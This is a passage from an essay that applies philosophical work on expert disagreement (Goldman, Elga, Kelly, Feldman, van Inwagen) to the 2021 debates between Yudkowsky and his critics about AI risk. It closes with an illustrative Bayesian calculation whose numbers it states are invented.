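Peter van Inwagen's *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* describes the same situation from the speaker's side. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom he considered a formidably able philosopher, understood every argument van Inwagen could give for this belief and still rejected it. How could van Inwagen be justified in keeping it?

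His best guess was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be "incommunicable", because he had done all he could to communicate it and Lewis had understood him perfectly. He was not confident in this guess. He was sure only that the question must have some good answer, since otherwise he would have to give up nearly all his philosophical beliefs, and his political beliefs as well.

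Lewis could say the same about van Inwagen. Van Inwagen uses a version of this point himself, against people who hold religion, but not their own opinions, to the Victorian writer W. K. Clifford's rule that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. If a philosopher's private insight can count as evidence, van Inwagen asks, how can anyone be confident that religious believers don't have such insights too?

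*Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson debated self-improvement, is less sympathetic to van Inwagen. It describes him as most certain that he must somehow be justified in disagreeing with someone much smarter who understood all the same arguments. This is a fair summary except for "much smarter", which the blog added. Van Inwagen praises Lewis but doesn't rank himself below him.

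In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Each is reasonable until they compare notes. They then know that something has gone wrong with one of them, but not which one, so both should suspend judgment. Feldman thinks the same applies to private insights, because learning that somebody else has evidence is itself evidence, and you can't favour your own insight simply because you had it.

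Yudkowsky's position was initially stronger than van Inwagen's. He didn't grant that his critics understood him, and a misunderstanding would explain why they disagreed. They could also test whether they had misunderstood him. But after Shah accepted the point about consequentialism, restated MIRI's view passably and still disagreed, Yudkowsky's position was much closer to that of van Inwagen, who granted that David Lewis understood his arguments and rejected them anyway.

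If Yudkowsky's unexplained intuitions shouldn't move a listener, the optimists' shouldn't either. Ngo had a sense of what training tends to produce, and Christiano had a sense of how technologies usually develop, but neither could write all of it down. Yudkowsky had reason to complain that people who profess modesty are relying on theories they haven't stated. A listener who ignored both sides would keep his earlier beliefs, which might not be optimistic.

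Yudkowsky's intuitions still require more evidence than Ngo's, because he needed them to rule out most outcomes, while Ngo needed his only to keep a broad range open.

### Goldman's tests for a novice

Feldman's example assumes that the two people at the window see equally well. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what novices can do when they don't know which of two experts is better. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

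A novice usually can't judge the technical premises of an argument, but he can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only come from practice at debating. Nobody clearly won the 2021 conversations by this test. Yudkowsky had a reply to almost everything, but he had been hearing similar objections for years, and he had little to offer when Ngo asked for successful predictions. Ngo couldn't say where expected utility would stop describing AI. Shah did well when he produced the concrete examples that Yudkowsky had predicted optimists would avoid.

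Counting heads seems to favour the optimists, since most of the people who argued with Yudkowsky were less pessimistic than he was. Goldman shows why a count can mislead. Suppose expert X already believes a claim H. Learning that expert Y believes it too should raise your confidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's devoted follower agrees with him whether he is right or wrong. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence that he is right. Likewise, if Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence.

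Nobody in the conversations was a blind follower, but the people on each side had not formed their views independently. Soares had worked with Yudkowsky for years, and Cotra said that Open Philanthropy took much of its thinking from Shulman. Goldman allows that someone who has heard an expert's reasons can still add evidence by agreeing, if he looked for flaws and would have rejected the claim had he found them. Shah fits that description, so his agreement that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger is better evidence for that part of Yudkowsky's case than Soares's agreement is. Shah's disagreement with the conclusion is likewise evidence against it.

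Credentials favour Yudkowsky's critics. OpenAI hired Ngo and DeepMind hired Shah, while Yudkowsky is self-taught and helped to found the institute that employs him. However, Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. If Yudkowsky is right that civilisation has lost the idea he cares about, nobody can certify that he has it. Credentials are therefore a poor test of people who think a whole field is missing something, a group that includes some pioneers and many more cranks.

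On bias, Goldman cites a study of research into new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Ngo and Shah worked for companies that build advanced AI, so a novice has some reason to discount their optimism. But MIRI depends on donors who are worried about AI, and Yudkowsky had spent most of his adult life on the subject. Christiano, who had left OpenAI to run a non-profit, had less obvious reasons to lean towards optimism, though people working on a problem may well want to think they can succeed.

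Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't judge this today, but anybody standing in Santa Fe on that day can. If someone's predictions like this keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person has special knowledge. A correct prediction counts for more when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely.

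Yudkowsky's record is mixed, and most of it concerns how fast AI would improve or what companies would sell. The forecast he cared about most was extinction, and if it came true, nobody would be left to change their mind about him. A listener therefore needs claims that follow from the same insight and can be tested earlier, which is roughly what Ngo had been asking for.

### Whether equals should meet in the middle

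Philosophers have long disputed what two people should do when they respect each other and still disagree. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give the opinion of someone you consider an equal the same weight as your own. Suppose you watch a horse race with a friend, and you think Horse A won but your friend thinks Horse B did. If you considered yourselves equally good judges before the race, you should now give each answer a 50% probability.

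If you instead gave yourself a 70% chance of being right every time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you had been right about seventy times and your friend about thirty. You would then believe you were the better judge without ever having found out who won a race. Elga calls this bootstrapping and considers it absurd.

Christensen (2007) takes a similar position in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. He starts from the fact that people have limited evidence and don't always respond to it well. Elga borrows an example from him in which two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280. The first friend can reasonably trust his own answer, because he would have said beforehand that a wildly implausible answer was probably the wrong one. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and each has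 been wrong about half the time in such cases, each should again give his own answer a 50% chance of being right.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects this approach. He argues that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, an equal's disagreement alone needn't make your belief less rational. By equals he means people who know the evidence equally well and are alike in intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In a passage that Elga quotes, he says that what is reasonable typically depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. If you have and the other person hasn't, you may keep your belief and they should revise theirs.

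The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they update by Bayes' rule, start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. This seems to support Elga's side, but Kelly points out that starting from the same probabilities amounts to agreeing in advance on what any piece of evidence would show. Ngo and Yudkowsky had no such agreement, as Soares had suspected.

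Kelly's view is of little use to someone listening to both sides, because the listener would already have to know which side had judged the evidence correctly. Elga's view is easier to apply, but it requires less of people in real disputes than the horse race suggests. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equal on abortion. If Ann tried to set all these disagreements aside, she would have too little left to judge Beth by.

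Yudkowsky and Christiano were in much the same position. They disagreed about takeoff, what people can learn from weaker AI, and whether reasoning from the deep nature of consequentialism is any good, so on Elga's account neither had to move halfway toward the other's view.

Elga's argument limits what Yudkowsky could conclude from being in the minority. He couldn't treat each new person who disagreed as more evidence that people lacked the concept unless he had separate evidence that he understood more than they did. He sometimes came close to doing this. But in his commentary on Christiano's essay, he also argued that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised the people who went along with gradualists. That is the right kind of evidence because it is independent of the disagreement, although Christiano disputed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky.

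The debate hasn't produced a settled rule. In a later paper, *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) admits that a policy of moving towards the other side's view can yield incoherent advice when the disagreement is about the policy itself. He makes an exception for that case and keeps the policy for many other subjects. *More hope for conciliationism* says it is still unclear whether evidence of your own fallibility should change your beliefs about the subject in dispute, but argues that if it should, equals should probably move towards each other's views.

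### Yudkowsky against modesty

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky had already argued against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the view that people should hardly ever expect to know better than the experts or the majority. Its defenders point out that cranks feel just as sure of themselves as people who are right. Yudkowsky answers that somebody who has looked carefully at the evidence may still have good reason to trust his conclusion, even if a crank could defend a bad one in the same words.

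One of Yudkowsky's main examples is the Bank of Japan. He believed it was creating too little money and that this was doing enormous harm to the Japanese economy. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and he thought the growth figures that followed supported him. He argued that an outsider could be right about this because the people running the bank had little to gain personally from getting it right.

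Events in AI have given him another argument. Good forecasters underestimated how well AI would do at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and again in 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who always deferred to those forecasters would have been badly unprepared.

But the book mostly defends a person's right to trust his own judgment, and Ngo had already agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his strong intuitions. A listener doesn't have those intuitions. The Bank of Japan example suggests what a listener could do. Yudkowsky had followed economists who made their case in public, rather than working out monetary policy alone, and he could then look at what happened to the economy. The book ends with advice to run experiments, place bets and admit mistakes. A listener who follows this advice will ask Yudkowsky for much the same things as Ngo and Christiano did.

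### What the claim is worth in numbers

Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance that an expert's insight is real. Suppose also that people with a real insight of this kind say nine times in ten that they have one they can't convey, and that people without one say so six times in ten. The second figure is high because people who have spent years on a wrong idea can be just as sincere. All the numbers here are invented. After hearing the claim, the listener should believe that the insight is real with probability

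0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

Hearing the expert repeat it shouldn't raise this any further, because he would repeat it in either case.

Now the expert tries to explain and fails. An expert whose skill is real and hard to teach would fail perhaps eight times in ten. Someone with no real insight might fail nine times in ten, since he would occasionally persuade people anyway. The failure therefore lowers the listener's confidence that the expert has real insight only from 27% to 25%. Critics are wrong to treat it as proof that there was nothing to explain, and it isn't a sign of depth either.

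A record of checked successes has a much larger effect. Suppose the expert answers five separate yes-or-no questions that depend on the insight, and that someone who has it has an 80% chance of getting each one right, while anyone else has a 50% chance. Five correct answers multiply the odds that the expert has the insight by (0.8 ÷ 0.5)⁵ ≈ 10.5, which raises the listener's probability from 25% to about 78%. Three right and two wrong would lower it to about 18%.

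An expert with a real insight can still make a wrong forecast, as Yudkowsky's experience with self-improvement suggests. If the listener would put the risk of catastrophe at 90% when the expert's insight is real and 30% when it isn't, his overall estimate starts at 42%. The claim and the failed explanation raise it to 45%, and five correct answers would raise it to 77%.
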